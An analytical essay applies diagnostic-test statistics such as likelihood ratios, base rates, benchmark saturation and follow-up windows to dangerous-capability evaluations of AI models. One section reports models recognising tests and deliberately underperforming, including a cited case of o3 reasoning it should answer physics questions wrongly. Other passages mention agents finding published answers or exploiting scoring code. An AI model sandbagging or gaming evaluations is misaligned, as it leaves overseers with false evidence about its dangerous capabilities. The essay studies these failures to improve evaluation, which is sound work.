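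*Accuracy of Xpert Clostridium difficile assay*, a meta-analysis of a test for a gut infection, reports similar likelihood ratios at lower and higher base rates. LR+ was 25.1 in six studies with a base rate below 15% and 21.2 in 16 studies with a higher one. LR− was 0.03 in both groups. One possible reason is that an infection is closer to a yes-or-no condition than high blood sugar is, which would leave fewer borderline cases to shift the ratio. The evidence for stability is limited, because the interval for LR+ in the low-base-rate group runs from 11.7 to 53.8 and the results within that group varied widely.

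Riley, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Summarising and validating test accuracy results across multiple studies*, tested transfer more directly. They left out one study at a time, used the remaining studies to predict the risks in it, and compared the predictions with the actual outcomes. One of their examples was a blood test for patients at risk of low calcium after thyroid surgery. Keeping sensitivity and specificity constant and updating the base rate gave better predictions than using average risks. In a study where 3 of 26 patients had the outcome, the average risks predicted 7.2 cases and the updated risks predicted 4.0.

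This is only weak support for carrying over the ratio. There were just five studies, and the 95% prediction interval for observed cases divided by predicted cases in a new population ran from 0.56 to 1.74.

Their other example was a condition defined by a cut-off on a continuous trait. Eleven studies used the same brand of ear thermometer to detect fever in children, with the same cut-off of 38.0 °C and the same reference method. Sensitivity still ranged from 26% to 97%. The base rate did not explain this, since two studies in which 42% of the children had a fever found sensitivities of 26% and 71%. The risk of fever after a positive result did carry over between studies. It was 97% in the pooled data, because specificity was so high in every study that almost any child with a positive reading had a fever.

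These data support the reply for cases where the mix stays fixed. They don't show that mixes are usually similar, and researchers seldom record enough information to check. Only 14 of the 92 systematic reviews included in the 2023 analysis discussed the spectrum effect as a possible influence on accuracy.

### Each generation of models moves the population

AI models also lie on a continuum, in how many steps of a harmful task they can complete and how reliably. New models move the tested group across a developer's threshold much faster than the blood sugar of a human population could change. The improvement in Anthropic's models described at the start took only two months.

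In Brenner and Gefeller's model, suppose an evaluator estimated the likelihood ratios when 15.9% of AI models were above the threshold, and this share rises to 50% with the next generation. The result depends on which numbers the evaluator updates.

| | Risk after a positive result | Risk after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| True values for the new generation | 92% | 7.8% |
| Old ratios, new base rate | 96% | 12% |
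| Old ratios, old base rate | 83% | 2.5% |

Using the old ratios with the new base rate overstates the risk (the probability that the model has the capability) after both positive and negative results. Keeping the old base rate is more dangerous, because it makes a negative result look three times as reassuring as it should.

The capabilities of real models may not shift as a single bell curve. The first models to cross a threshold will mostly be just above it, and developers who want to avoid extra safeguards have a reason to keep other models just below it. Many models would then be close to the threshold. If the reference set contained mainly strong positive controls and old, weak models, the old likelihood ratios would overstate the evidence from both positive and negative results. After a negative result, evaluators would therefore underestimate the risk.

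### A check by capability band

An evaluator can check for this problem by dividing the reference models into bands according to how far each is above or below the threshold. The evaluator must not use the test's own scores to assign the bands, because models that the test misjudges would be put in the wrong one. A longer investigation by experts or an uplift trial would be a better basis. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* points out that the usual definition of sensitivity does not name a reference population, and the bands are a practical way to describe one.

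The previous section used 100 reference models. Of the 10 capable models, 8 tested positive, as did 9 of the 90 others. Suppose these counts break down as follows.

| Band | Models | Positive results | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, well above the threshold | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Capable, just above | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Not capable, just below | 30 | 8 | 27% |
| Not capable, far below | 60 | 1 | 1.7% |

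The overall LR+ is 8 and the LR− is 0.22, as before. But comparing the capable models only with the 30 that fall just short gives an LR+ of 0.8 / 0.27, or 3.0, while comparing them only with the 60 weak models gives 48. Even with these small counts, the difference in false-positive rates between the two lower bands is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the ratio of the rates runs from about 2 to 120.

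The next step is to recalculate the ratios for the mix of models that the evaluator now has to judge. Let a be the share of capable models that are just above the threshold and b the share of the others that are just below it. Then

sensitivity = 0.50a + 1.00(1 − a)

false-positive rate = 0.27b + 0.017(1 − b)

In the reference set, a is 0.4 and b is one third. If a is 0.75 and b is 0.8 in the new generation, sensitivity falls to 62.5% and the false-positive rate rises to 21.7%. LR+ is then 2.9 instead of 8, and LR− is 0.48 instead of 0.22. Even if the base rate is still 10%, the risk is 24% instead of 47% after a positive result, and 5.1% instead of 2.4% after a negative one.

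This calculation assumes that old and new models in the same band test positive equally often. The assumption would be false if the test, or the way models respond to it, had changed. The next section covers these changes.

The least certain figure in the example is the 50% for capable models just above the threshold, because it comes from only four models. Its 95% interval is 7% to 93%, so the new LR− could be between 0.06 and 0.89. With 40 such models, half of them testing positive, the range would narrow to between 0.32 and 0.63. Evaluators should therefore focus on borderline reference models, although these are harder to label than extreme ones. Versions of a model saved at different stages of training might provide more borderline cases, but they are closely related and would provide less evidence than the same number of independent models.

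Irwig, Bossuyt and colleagues (2002), in *Evidence base of clinical diagnosis*, argue for studying varied populations so that researchers can see how much a test's performance depends on known characteristics and how much variation remains unexplained. An evaluator with many reference models could use regression instead of bands, as Elie and Coste did for the smear test. They fitted one regression that predicts the odds of disease from a woman's characteristics alone and a second that also includes her test result. Subtracting the first set of coefficients from the second gives the logarithm of the LR for each kind of patient. They estimated the uncertainty by refitting both regressions to 2,000 random resamples of the data.

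Elie and Coste use "spectrum bias" for differences that affect the likelihood ratios and "spectrum effect" for differences in sensitivity or specificity, which they regard as harmless if the ratios do not change. An evaluator who adopts that distinction should check both LR+ and LR−, because any change in sensitivity or specificity changes at least one of them. For example, LR+ is 12 both for a sensitivity of 60% with a false-positive rate of 5% and for a sensitivity of 84% with a rate of 7%, but LR− is 0.42 in the first case and 0.17 in the second.

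For a single new model, a and b become probabilities. An evaluator has to estimate how likely the model is to be just above the threshold if it is capable, and just below it if it is not. General ability scores can help with this. If they are not enough, the evaluator can report the ratios for the two borderline bands alone, which in this example are 1.9 for a positive result and 0.68 for a negative one.

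## Checking whether the scores still mean the same

An evaluator who adjusts for the mix of models still assumes that a given score means what it meant when the reference models took the test. This assumption can fail because developers give models better tools during testing, models may have seen the tasks in training, and benchmark authors correct faulty tasks. Each can raise scores without a proportionate increase in how dangerous the models are.

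### When every score rises

Suppose scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 1 among dangerous models and 0 among the others, and a positive result is a score of at least 1.5. Better tools then raise every score by one or two points, but the same models remain dangerous and the evaluator keeps the old threshold. The risks below assume a base rate of 10%.

| Rise in scores | Dangerous models that test positive | Other models that test positive | LR+ | LR− | Risk after a positive result | Risk after a negative result |
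|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 6.7% | 4.6 | 0.74 | 34% | 7.6% |
| 1 point | 69.1% | 30.9% | 2.2 | 0.45 | 20% | 4.7% |
| 2 points | 93.3% | 69.1% | 1.35 | 0.22 | 13% | 2.3% |

The test ranks the models equally well in all three rows. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random dangerous model outscores a random harmless one, stays at 0.76. An evaluator who monitored only that figure would not notice that a positive result had lost most of its value as evidence of danger. The LR for a score of exactly 1.5 also changes, from 2.7 at first to 1 after a one-point rise and 0.37 after a two-point rise, when the score becomes evidence against danger.

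After a two-point rise, the old ratios overstate the risk for both positive and negative results. If scores fell, perhaps because a developer tested with fewer tools, the old ratios would understate the risk, and a model that tested negative would look safer than it was.

### How fast scores have risen

Cybench is a set of 40 hacking challenges taken from competitions. Anthropic began using it in February 2025. Fourteen months later, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the challenges the company ran, in each of ten trials. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 89% and Claude Opus 4.6 had also solved 100%. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about its best models.

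CyberGym has 1,507 tasks that involve reproducing known flaws in real software. Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview scored 83%, so the newer model failed about half as often, although the two were level on Cybench. The difference was even larger when Anthropic asked models to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 originally succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview succeeded reliably in a later, formal version of the task.

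Much of this rise was a real gain in dangerous skill. An evaluator who dismissed it as drift and raised the threshold would have done so just as the models became more dangerous. According to Stanford's AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months", so evaluators will face this decision often.

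### Elicitation, training on test material and corrected tasks

Scores depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Outside testers of Mythos Preview limited how much text it could process, and its performance was still improving when it reached the limit, so Anthropic treats those results as a lower bound. A likelihood ratio from reference models tested with a small limit would not apply to a new model tested with a large one.

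Better elicitation may not raise all scores equally. If it raised only the dangerous models' mean score, from 1 to 2, LR+ at the old threshold would increase from 4.6 to about 10. This is plausible when extra time or tools help only models that have the underlying skill.

Training on test material can have the opposite effect. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reports warnings that exposure to benchmark items can make a model seem to generalise better than it does. If this raised the harmless models' mean score by half a point and left the dangerous models' mean unchanged, LR+ would fall to 1.9 and the area under the curve to 0.64.

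Correcting a benchmark can change scores just as much. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark, including instructions that contradicted the official answer. For 13 AI models, the average share of tasks solved on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when the flawed tasks were excluded.

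These averages imply that the models passed only about 1.6% of the flawed tasks, so including those tasks roughly halved the average score. With a threshold of 30%, the correction would move the average model from negative to positive even though the model hadn't changed. The correction may be this large partly because Kirgis and colleagues looked first at tasks that almost every model failed, which would have made them less likely to find faulty tasks that models passed anyway.

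### What a new threshold can repair

If every score rises by two points, raising the threshold from 1.5 to 3.5 restores all the original ratios. The evaluator has to know the size of the rise, and can measure it by running some of the old reference models under the new conditions. Choosing a threshold that flags the same share of models as before is not a substitute, because it would hide a real increase in danger.

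Changing the threshold does not fix a test that has become worse at separating dangerous models from other models. In the example of training on test material, a threshold of 2 would bring the false-positive rate back to 6.7%, but only 15.9% of dangerous models would test positive, so LR+ would be 2.4. The evaluator could restore an LR+ of 4.6 by raising the threshold to 3.5, but the test would then detect only 0.6% of dangerous models.

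A threshold also cannot be higher than the maximum score. Suppose every score would have risen by two points, but the test's maximum is 2.5. To offset the rise, the evaluator needs a threshold of 3.5, but the highest one available is 2.5, which gives an LR+ of 2.2. Models that would have had different scores above 2.5 now all score 2.5.

### Saturated benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation as the loss of a benchmark's ability to distinguish reliably between the best models. They compare the gap between the first and fifth scores with the gap's standard error:

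R = (first score − fifth score) / standard error

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The saturation index approaches 1 when the leading scores are too close to tell apart. Of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation.

That count depends on a debatable choice. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a benchmark had only the square root of its number of questions. For a benchmark with 400 questions and leading scores of 95% and 90%, this gives an index of 0.70, while using all 400 questions would give less than 0.001. When they used the full number of questions for every benchmark, the ranking stayed similar, but only 18% of benchmarks remained in the same saturation category.

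They also found that keeping test questions private gave little protection against saturation. This is weak evidence, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. A benchmark can also saturate because models improve, so private questions may still help prevent training on the test.

Saturated benchmarks, on which models score close to the maximum, can hide differences that matter for safety. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, many early comparisons of Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used saturated benchmarks, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing attacks. Some comparisons also used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, so evaluators should record a model's exact version as well as its name.

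A low score on a saturated test can be reassuring even when a high score means little, as with the biology question sets discussed earlier. But few models of any kind fail such an easy test, so most new models would get an uninformative high score.

The usual remedy is a harder test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs simulated computer networks that lack active defenders. It expects that these will no longer separate the most capable models, and plans to use defended networks instead. Each time evaluators replace a test, they have to estimate the likelihood ratio again by running the new test on reference models.

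Another approach is to examine how models solve the easy tasks. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers gave an AI judge only transcripts of correct solutions and asked it to compare models in pairs.

The paper used these comparisons to predict how 16 newer models would do on harder tasks. Its error was 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of the older ones, but that baseline is easy to beat when models keep improving. The method did no better than the baseline in four of ten tests on mathematics and science. It also underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025, which is a worse error in a danger test than overestimating them.

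### What the logs add

A log records what a model did during a test, including its reasoning and tool use. Kirgis and colleagues collect cases in which logs showed that a score was misleading. Some agents scored too high because they found published answers or exploited errors in the scoring code. Others scored too low because a tool failed, the grader rejected correct work or the model refused the task. One scoring error lowered a result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Refusals are especially relevant to dangerous-capability evaluations because a model that refuses may still have the skill.

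Log review could change a likelihood ratio considerably. Among the 100 reference models used earlier, 8 of the 10 capable models tested positive, as did 9 of the 90 others. Suppose the logs show that three of the nine false positives had found the answers, and that one of the two capable models that tested negative had failed only because of a broken tool. After correction, 9 of the 10 capable models and 6 of the 90 others test positive. LR+ rises from 8 to 13.5, and LR− falls from 0.22 to 0.11.

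An evaluator who reads only the logs of misclassified models will make the test look better than it is. If one of the eight true positives had also found the answers, the corrected LR+ would be 12 and LR− would be 0.21, almost the same as before. Reviewers should therefore read logs from all four groups without knowing which models are capable. The corrected ratios apply only to new models whose logs get the same review. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking any automated labels against human judgments on logs not used to write the labelling rules.

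### The gap between tests and use

Even an accurate score may not predict what happens after release. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evaluation gap" and give three reasons for it. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, performance on them does not reliably predict behaviour in real use, and testers cannot anticipate every way a model might fail.

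In one of their examples, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but had similar benchmark scores to more reliable versions. When scores are similar in both groups, their likelihood ratio for those errors is near 1, and moving the threshold would not help.

Bengio and colleagues write that tests often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because real tasks are more complex. But they also report that models can underperform in tests, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. As a result, dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

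### Evaluation awareness and negative results

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, affects the likelihood ratio if it causes dangerous models to score lower than they could. Suppose the base rate is again 10%, a test is positive for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of others, and some of the dangerous models then start to score like harmless ones.

| Dangerous models that score like harmless ones | Sensitivity | LR+ | LR− | Risk after a positive result | Risk after a negative result |
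|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 9 | 0.11 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 82% | 8.2 | 0.20 | 48% | 2.2% |
| 25% | 70% | 7 | 0.33 | 44% | 3.6% |
| Half | 50% | 5 | 0.56 | 36% | 5.8% |
| All | 10% | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |

If half of them do so, LR+ falls from 9 to 5, so a positive result is still fairly strong evidence. LR− rises from 0.11 to 0.56, so a negative result no longer halves the odds of danger. The negative result weakens more because it depends on the share of dangerous models that the test misses. That share was originally only 10%, so a few more misses increase it by a large proportion.

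Models are increasingly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations (413) and which came from real use (333). The area under the curve ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. A 2025 study Li and colleagues cite found values up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models acting as agents, but it used different transcripts and questions.

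These figures measure whether models recognise a test when asked directly, not how many models underperform. A model may recognise a test and behave no differently. Li and colleagues treat the direct question as giving an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, but this assumes honest answers, which the study did not test.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, but with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers increased or reduced awareness. In some, this changed how safely models behaved, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or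 removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Much of this work concerns safe behaviour, so it gives little indication of how often models solve fewer tasks than they could.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models, which found that evaluation awareness consists of at least three weakly related traits. Only one of 15 correlations between its measures was statistically significant. An evaluator therefore cannot convert a single score for a model's ability to recognise tests into a row of the table above.

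Logs can reveal some underperformance. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because a good score would count against it. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model check 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for deliberate underperformance or refusals. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator thezvi objects that such a check relies on models' intentions appearing in their visible reasoning, and might fail just when the danger is greatest. If a check of 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts found no reasoning about deliberate underperformance, the 95% upper bound on the frequency of such reasoning would be 0.3%, but underperformance that didn't show in the transcripts could be more common.

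Positive controls that always try their best would not reveal the problem, because they would still show a sensitivity of 90%. Evaluators can compare test results with behaviour in real use, as OpenAI has done with predicted and observed rates, but real use may contain few attempts at the dangerous task. Until they have better evidence, they could report LR− for several assumed rates of underperformance. In this example, an evaluator who could rule out only rates above 25% would report an LR− of 0.11 to 0.33 and a risk of 1.2% to 3.6% after a negative result.

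## Choosing the follow-up window

The likelihood ratio can change with the length of the follow-up window, even if the test and the mix of models stay the same. A deployment that first leads to harm in its third year counts as harmless under a one-year window but harmful under a ten-year window. The two windows therefore define different outcomes, each with its own ratio.

### One test, three windows

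Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 deployments test positive. The hazard is the rate at which harm occurs among units that have not yet had it. Let it be 0.2 a year for the positives and 0.02 a year for the negatives, and let both stay constant. Then

risk by time t = 1 − e^(−hazard × t)

For one year, this gives risks of 18.1% and 2.0%. These match the risks in the earlier population in which 20% of units tested positive, so LR+ is again 4.0.

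Over ten years, the risk of harm is 86.5% after a positive result and 18.1% after a negative one. Harm follows in 1,729 deployments that tested positive and 1,450 that tested negative, so sensitivity is 1,729 / 3,179, or 54.4%. Of the 6,821 deployments without harm, 271 had tested positive, so the false positive rate is 3.97%. LR+ is therefore 54.4 / 3.97, or 13.7.

| Window | Risk after a positive result | Risk after a negative result | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | LR+ | LR− | Risk ratio |
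|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 18.1% | 2.0% | 5.2% | 69.6% | 82.7% | 4.0 | 0.37 | 9.2 |
| 5 years | 63.2% | 9.5% | 20.3% | 62.4% | 90.8% | 6.8 | 0.41 | 6.6 |
| 10 years | 86.5% | 18.1% | 31.8% | 54.4% | 96.0% | 13.7 | 0.47 | 4.8 |

LR+ rises because positives leave the harmless group ten times as fast as negatives, and LR− moves closer to 1 because more of the negatives eventually lead to harm.

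An assessor who combines a likelihood ratio from one follow-up window with a base rate from another will get the risk wrong. The ten-year LR+ and the one-year base rate give a risk of 43% after a positive result, but the true one-year risk is 18%. The one-year LR+ and the ten-year base rate give 65%, but the true ten-year risk is 86%.

The window affects LR+ so much here because harm is common. If both hazards were a thousand times lower, LR+ would be about 3.6 for all three windows. For a rare catastrophe with constant hazards, a longer window raises the base rate but hardly changes LR+.

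### Risk ratios and hazard ratios

The table's last column shows the risk ratio, the risk after a positive result divided by the risk after a negative one. It falls from 9.2 to 4.8 while LR+ rises. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' hazards at the same moment, stays at 10 throughout. The three ratios are easy to confuse because people can use any of them to describe how much more dangerous a positive result is.

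A formula in *Population attributable fraction*, an epidemiology paper, connects two of them. If λ is the negative group's hazard multiplied by the length of the window, and h is the hazard ratio, then

risk ratio = (1 − e^(−hλ)) / (1 − e^(−λ))

The risk ratio falls because a risk cannot exceed 100%. After ten years the negatives have a risk of 18.1%, so the ratio could not be above 5.5 even if every positive deployment led to harm. The paper treats the risk ratio and the hazard ratio as close when the hazard is 0.10 or below, but how close they are also depends on the size of the hazard ratio. With a hazard of 0.10 and a hazard ratio of 7, the formula gives a risk ratio of only 5.3.

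Dumas and Stensrud (2025) write in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* that people in medicine often misread hazard ratios as risk ratios. They recommend comparing risks at stated times instead, which answers the questions patients ask.

A hazard ratio does not determine the likelihood ratio either. As the earlier comparison of two populations showed, the likelihood ratio also depends on the share of units that test positive. An assessor who finds only a hazard ratio in a published study therefore cannot use it in Bayes' rule.

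### When the hazards converge

LR+ does not necessarily rise as the window lengthens. If developers improve their safeguards, the hazard among positive deployments may fall to that of negative deployments. If an openly available tool gives every model the same capability, the hazard among negative deployments may rise instead. The next table shows LR+ if either change occurs suddenly after one year. It also includes a case in which each deployment's hazard stays constant but some positive deployments have a higher hazard than others.

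| Hazards per year | LR+, 1 year | LR+, 5 years | LR+, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.2 and 0.02 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 13.7 |
| Positives fall to 0.02 after one year | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Negatives rise to 0.2 after one year | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Half the positives constant at 0.38, half at 0.02; negatives at 0.02 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

Once the hazards are equal, positives and negatives leave the harmless group at the same rate, so the false-positive rate stays at 17.3%. Most new harm then comes from the negatives, because there are more of them, so sensitivity falls. If the positives' hazard fell to 0.02 only after five years, LR+ would rise to 6.8 and then drop to 5.2 by year ten. Convergence also matters when harm is rare. With hazards a thousand times lower, the values in the second row would fall from 3.6 to 1.6.

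In the last row, the positives are a mix of dangerous deployments and false alarms. The dangerous ones tend to cause harm early, which leaves mostly false alarms. The average hazard among the remaining positives falls from 0.2 to 0.03 in ten years, although no individual hazard has changed. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) raises the same problem for AI agents, which seem less likely to fail the longer they work on a task. The paper argues that results from many tasks cannot show whether the hazard really falls during a task or the tasks just differ in difficulty.

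The difference matters for the next model that tests positive. If safeguards have reduced the hazard, they may also lower the new model's hazard from the start. But if the hazard fell only because the dangerous deployments had already caused harm, a new positive deployment still starts with an average hazard of 0.2.

Cancer research has a real example of a signal that weakens as follow-up lengthens. In *Common analysis pitfalls in longitudinal ctDNA studies*, Hlauschek, Dandachi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data on 228 breast-cancer patients whose blood had been tested for tumour DNA before surgery. Sensitivity for relapse fell from 72% at one year to 43% at three, while specificity remained high. If specificity was about 93% at both times, LR+ fell from roughly 10 to 6. They explain that positive results usually predict early relapses better than late ones.

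*Neuropsychological Measures that Predict Progression from Mild Cognitive Impairment*, a meta-analysis, found a different pattern for dementia. The specificity of naming tests was 85% in three studies lasting 12 to 24 months and 65% in three lasting 31 to 36 months. Within a single group of patients followed over time, specificity can fall only if people who tested negative develop dementia at a higher rate than those who tested positive. More likely, the studies had different patients or used the tests differently, and the paper urges caution about the result. It is therefore better to calculate results for several windows from the same records than to compare short studies with long ones.

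### Harm by a date and harm at a date

The sensitivities so far count all harm up to the end of the window. Heagerty, Lumley and Pepe (2000), in *Time-Dependent ROC Curves for Censored Survival Data and a Diagnostic Marker*, proposed ROC curves for outcomes of this kind. At a given threshold, the definitions are

cumulative sensitivity at t = P(positive | harm by time t)

specificity at t = P(negative | no harm by time t)

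Heagerty and Zheng (2005), in *Survival model predictive accuracy and ROC curves*, developed measures that instead concern the units still free of harm at each moment. Specificity keeps the same definition, but sensitivity becomes

incident sensitivity at t = P(positive | harm at time t)

Dividing this by the false-positive rate gives

LR+ for harm at time t = hazard among positives / average hazard among all units still free of harm

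With constant hazards, this ratio is 3.6 (0.2 / 0.056) at the start and 7.4 (0.2 / 0.027) after ten years. It approaches the hazard ratio of 10 as positives become rarer among the remaining units.

The two versions can lead to very different conclusions about an old test result. If the positives' hazard falls to 0.02 after one year, LR+ for harm at any later moment is 1, so the original score doesn't help predict new harm. LR+ for harm by year five is still 2.3, but only because it counts harm in the first year.

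*A comparison of landmark methods and time-dependent ROC methods* (Bansal and Heagerty, 2019) recommends the cumulative version for one-time decisions, such as whom to enrol in intensive screening, and the incident version for recurring decisions, such as who should receive the next donor organ. By that reasoning, a developer deciding whether to release a model needs the LR for harm by a given date. If it is deciding in month nine whether the original test still justifies keeping the model available, it needs the LR for harm from then on.

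Bansal and Heagerty illustrate the difference with 775 patients who had multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. For one protein measured at the start, the hazard ratio for death fell from 1.56 at one year to 1.08 at five, and the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.62 to 0.53, almost to chance. They also used a simpler method, which restarts follow-up at chosen dates for everyone still alive and averages over all the time that remains. With this method, the hazard ratio fell only from 1.25 to 1.07, because the average for the first year already included the later years.

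A third definition compares units that have the outcome at time t with units that remain free of it until a fixed later date. Kamarudin, Cox and Kolamunnage-Dona (2017), in *Time-dependent ROC curve analysis in medical research*, note that breast-cancer screening studies typically set this date at two years. The group without the outcome stays the same for every t, but the assessor can't know which units belong to it until the fixed date.

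### Models withdrawn before the window ends

Developers often withdraw or replace a model before the window ends. Statisticians call such a model censored, meaning that the assessor knows no harm occurred up to that point but not what would have happened afterwards.

Suppose developers withdraw every deployment with a positive evaluation result that is still harmless after one year, but keep those with negative results running for five. An assessor who counts the withdrawn deployments as harmless gets a five-year LR+ of 1.7. An assessor who excludes them gets an infinite LR+, because every positive deployment left in the data led to harm. With constant hazards and no withdrawals, the ratio would have been 6.8. Recovering that number from these records requires an assumption about the hazard of positive deployments after the first year.

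If some positives remain in use, the Kaplan–Meier method can estimate the risk. For each interval, it calculates the share of deployments under observation that stayed free of harm, then multiplies these shares. For example, 363 of the 2,000 positives lead to harm in the first year, and developers then withdraw half of the other 1,637. Of the roughly 819 still in use, 148 lead to harm in the second year. Counting the withdrawn deployments as harmless gives a two-year risk of 511 / 2,000, or 26%. Kaplan–Meier gives the correct risk of 1 − 0.819 × 0.819, or 33%.

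The assessor does the same for the negatives and combines the two estimates. If p is the share of units that test positive, R1 the risk for positives and R0 the risk for negatives, then

sensitivity = pR1 / [pR1 + (1 − p)R0]

false-positive rate = p(1 − R1) / [p(1 − R1) + (1 − p)(1 − R0)]

Hlauschek and colleagues show how much unequal censoring can distort a simple count. With no censoring added to the breast-cancer data, the simple proportions imply an LR+ of 6.7. When they simulated losing 20% of the positive patients and 5% of the negative patients each year, the proportions implied an LR+ of 3.9.

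The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that withdrawn models would have had the same later risk as those that remained. If developers withdraw models at the first signs of misuse, the remaining models are safer than the withdrawn ones, and the method understates the risk. An assessor should therefore record why each model was withdrawn.

Assessors can also treat replacement as a competing event, which ends the risk, instead of as missing information. The usual method is then the Aalen–Johansen estimator, which estimates the share of units that have the outcome before any competing event. If developers replaced deployments at an average rate of one a year, harm would occur before replacement in 0.2 / 1.2, or 17%, of positive deployments and 0.02 / 1.02, or 2%, of negative ones. LR+ for harm over a deployment's actual lifetime would be 3.9, however many years the assessor waited. Aalen–Johansen suits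 a forecast of harm under current replacement practice, while Kaplan–Meier suits a decision about keeping a model in use for longer.

### Harm that comes to light late

Harm can also occur within the window but become known only after it closes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a mean reporting delay of 170 days for 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles. If delays for other harms were exponentially distributed with the same mean, about 41% of the harms that occurred during a year would still be unreported at the end of that year. Waiting another year would reduce this to about 5%.

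In the two-hazard example, a delay in finding harm that affected all deployments equally would lower the apparent one-year LR+ only from 4.0 to 3.8, but it would lower the apparent base rate from 5.2% to 3.1%. Watching positive deployments more closely, as in the earlier example of uneven follow-up, would distort the likelihood ratios more. If people found harm from positive deployments immediately and harm from negative ones after the usual delay, LR− would appear to be 0.25 instead of 0.37, making a negative result look more reassuring than it is.

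The number of recorded harms can also jump for reasons unrelated to timing. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched an incident database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but estimated that the 2025 entries described at least 10,014 instances. Six of the 12 were individual cases, and the rest were safety tests and composite accounts. An assessor should keep the date of each harm separate from the date of its report, and wait until well after the window closes before calculating the ratio.

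### A window for models that last months

Doctors have no general rule for choosing a window. According to *How does age affect baseline screening mammography performance measures*, researchers "typically (and arbitrarily)" measure the sensitivity of breast screening over one year. The paper also uses two years, which is close to both a recommended screening interval and the time a tumour is detectable before it causes symptoms. *An algorithm for the classification of study designs* advises a window long enough that a unit without the outcome is unlikely to have it soon afterwards, but notes that researchers often settle for whatever data they have.

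For AI models, the first limit is how long the tested version stays in use. A successor may arrive within two months, as Claude Mythos Preview did, and even a deployed model can vary from week to week under the same name. The five- and ten-year windows used in recidivism research would mostly cover later models rather than the one tested. Three to twelve months is a better window for a hosted model that the developer controls. But if the developer publishes the model's weights, people can keep using their copies after a successor appears, so a longer window is appropriate.

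A short window can miss harm that takes time to carry out. Someone might use a model for a month and attempt an attack a year later. The assessor can allow for this by setting two periods, such as six months of use and a further 18 months in which harm from that use still counts. Investigators then have to link each harm to the model involved, which they may not be able to do.

Short windows also capture fewer harms. In the two-hazard example, 1,000 deployments followed for six months would produce about 27 harms, only eight of them from deployments that tested negative. LR+ would be 3.8, almost the same as for a year, but an estimate from so few harms would be imprecise.

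When an update changes the model substantially, the assessor should end follow-up for the old version and start a new unit with its own test. Otherwise a later result can distort the earlier record. For example, a deployment might test negative, cause no harm for nine months, and then test positive after an update. Counting it as positive from the beginning would credit the positive group with nine harmless months that belong to the version that tested negative.

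Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because a unit has to survive without the outcome long enough to join the group. Hlauschek and colleagues cite a tumour-DNA study in which the hazard ratio for relapse was 16.7 in a standard analysis and 25.2 in one that allowed patients' results to change over time.

### Use as the clock

If the follow-up window is measured in calendar time, a month with 1,000 users counts the same as a month with 100 million. But some risks appear only when people use a model on a large scale, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model may give only safe answers in a small trial but reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Their method forecasts such behaviour for up to a thousand times as many queries as the evaluators tested.

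Whether follow-up is measured in years or in queries can decide whether a test seems to work at all. Suppose positive deployments in the two-hazard example receive two million queries a year, negative ones receive 200,000, and one query in ten million leads to harm in both groups. The annual hazards are then 0.2 and 0.02, as before, and the one-year LR+ is 4.0. But after the same number of queries, both groups have the same risk and LR+ is 1, because the score predicts how much a deployment is used and not how dangerous each query is.

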